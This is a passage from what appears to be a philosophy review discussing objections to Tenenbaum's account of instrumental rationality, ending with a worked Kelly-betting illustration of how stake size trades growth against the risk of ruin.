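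Tenenbaum can say that the swimmer's action has begun with a gap, like the gaps in baking a cake. Brunero replies that there is no gap if the swimmer never does anything, just as no hole is left once someone has eaten the doughnut. Tenenbaum answers that turning down a party because of the race would already count as pursuing it. If the swimmer hasn't done even that, his fault may lie in his beliefs, since he expects to swim but doesn't expect to do what swimming requires. Brunero proposes a simpler remedy, which is to apply the theory to intentions as well as actions. Tenenbaum could accept this with little change to his view, though he would have to give up the claim that only action is basic.

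A harder problem is that we often don't know of any means that is sure to work. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, points out that this is normal when the end is a competitive career, health or wealth. Tenenbaum says that someone who lacks such a means can't be pursuing the end itself, but can be *trying* to achieve it, which is a different action with its own sufficient means. Paul objects that people who want to finish a marathon don't just aim to have tried. They skip a late party the night before because it would stop them finishing, whether or not going is compatible with trying.

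Tenenbaum replies that just adding probability to his principle doesn't work. A rule to take the means most likely to succeed would be too strict, because those means might damage a person's other ends. A rule to take some means that might succeed would be too lax, because someone who wants a house could satisfy it by chatting with a rich stranger who might buy her one. He thinks that trying has its own standards, and that someone trying to do something prefers, other things being equal, the means more likely to succeed. This partly answers Paul, since staying home makes finishing more likely, but Tenenbaum accepts that much more work is needed.

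Brunero adds that redescribing the end can excuse too much. Patty, who chairs a philosophy department, wants permission to hire a logician. Blackmailing the dean would certainly work, but she lobbies a committee instead, which may not. She seems rational, and Tenenbaum can describe her end as trying to get the hire. But suppose she could certainly get permission by collecting a form from the mathematics building, and lobbies only because she has a phobia of the building. The same redescription would excuse her. Tenenbaum accepts this if the phobia has led her to make avoiding the building one of her ends. That is consistent with leaving people's ends up to them, but it means he can't use the theory to criticize a fear for getting in the way of what she wants.

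Mayr worries that the theory gives too little guidance. It requires someone who wants to read *War and Peace* on holiday to read often enough, but it never settles whether to read now or go swimming. Tenenbaum thinks a more precise instruction would be unjustified, just as no theory can specify the exact moment a skydiver should jump. A reader who expects to keep putting the book off should adopt a stricter policy, such as reading ten pages before breakfast.

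Tenenbaum's theory gives even less guidance when success is uncertain. If a man on his way to see his friend Mary realizes that she may be out, the theory allows him to give up the visit without trying. Mayr finds this too permissive if seeing her is important and the trip is easy. Tenenbaum replies that instrumental rationality forbids giving up an end only if that end serves another end that one still has. If the man is trying to keep up the friendship, for instance, he may have to go.

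Tenenbaum gives people a similar freedom in pursuing money. Someone trying to make enough money must still decide how to balance safe gains against risky ones, and her attitude to risk makes her end more definite. Buchak treats this balance as a question about means, and Tenenbaum expects to permit even more attitudes to risk than she does.

### An illustration: growing the bankroll and staying in the game

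None of these philosophers applies the theory to Kelly betting, but a simple case illustrates how it would work. A bettor has $1,000 and can bet on the 60% coin at even money for as long as she likes. Her end is to grow the bankroll and stay in the game, and she is out if she ever falls below $100. If she always stakes the same fraction, her prospects are:

| Stake | Growth per toss | Chance of ever falling below $100 |
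|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.002 | practically 0 |
| 10% | 0.015 | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.020 | 8–10% |
| 30% | 0.015 | 43–48% |
| 40% | −0.002 | 100% |

Her end rules out staking nothing, because her bankroll would never grow, and staking 40%, because she would eventually be out of the game. It also rules out 30%, because a 20% stake gives her faster growth and a better chance of staying in. Tenenbaum calls this a Pareto preference, meaning that one option serves every end involved better than the other. This reasoning depends on her end being long-run growth. If she wanted the highest *average* wealth instead, 30% would serve that part of her end better, and she would have to decide how much safety to give up for it.

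For stakes between 1% and 20%, more growth means more risk, and her end doesn't determine how much risk to accept. She may choose full Kelly (20%) or half Kelly (10%). There is no exact point at which a stake becomes too small, though 0.1% would add only about 2% to her money in a typical run of 100 tosses. Andreou would add that she shouldn't settle for 1% if she regards its results as merely satisfactory and those of 10% as great.

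Small increases in her stake can tempt her as they tempt the self-torturer. Raising it from 10% to 10.1% adds a little growth and hardly any risk, but a hundred such increases take her to 20%, where her chance of having to stop is roughly a hundred times higher. A fixed rule such as half Kelly protects her from this, as long as she makes an exception for sure wins.

She also can't switch between acceptable stakes however she likes. Stakes of 10% and 20% are each acceptable, but if she alternates between them for no particular reason, her growth averages just under 0.018 per toss and she has a 3–4% chance of ever falling below $100. A steady stake of 13% would serve both parts of her end better, giving her slightly faster growth and reducing that chance to less than 1%.
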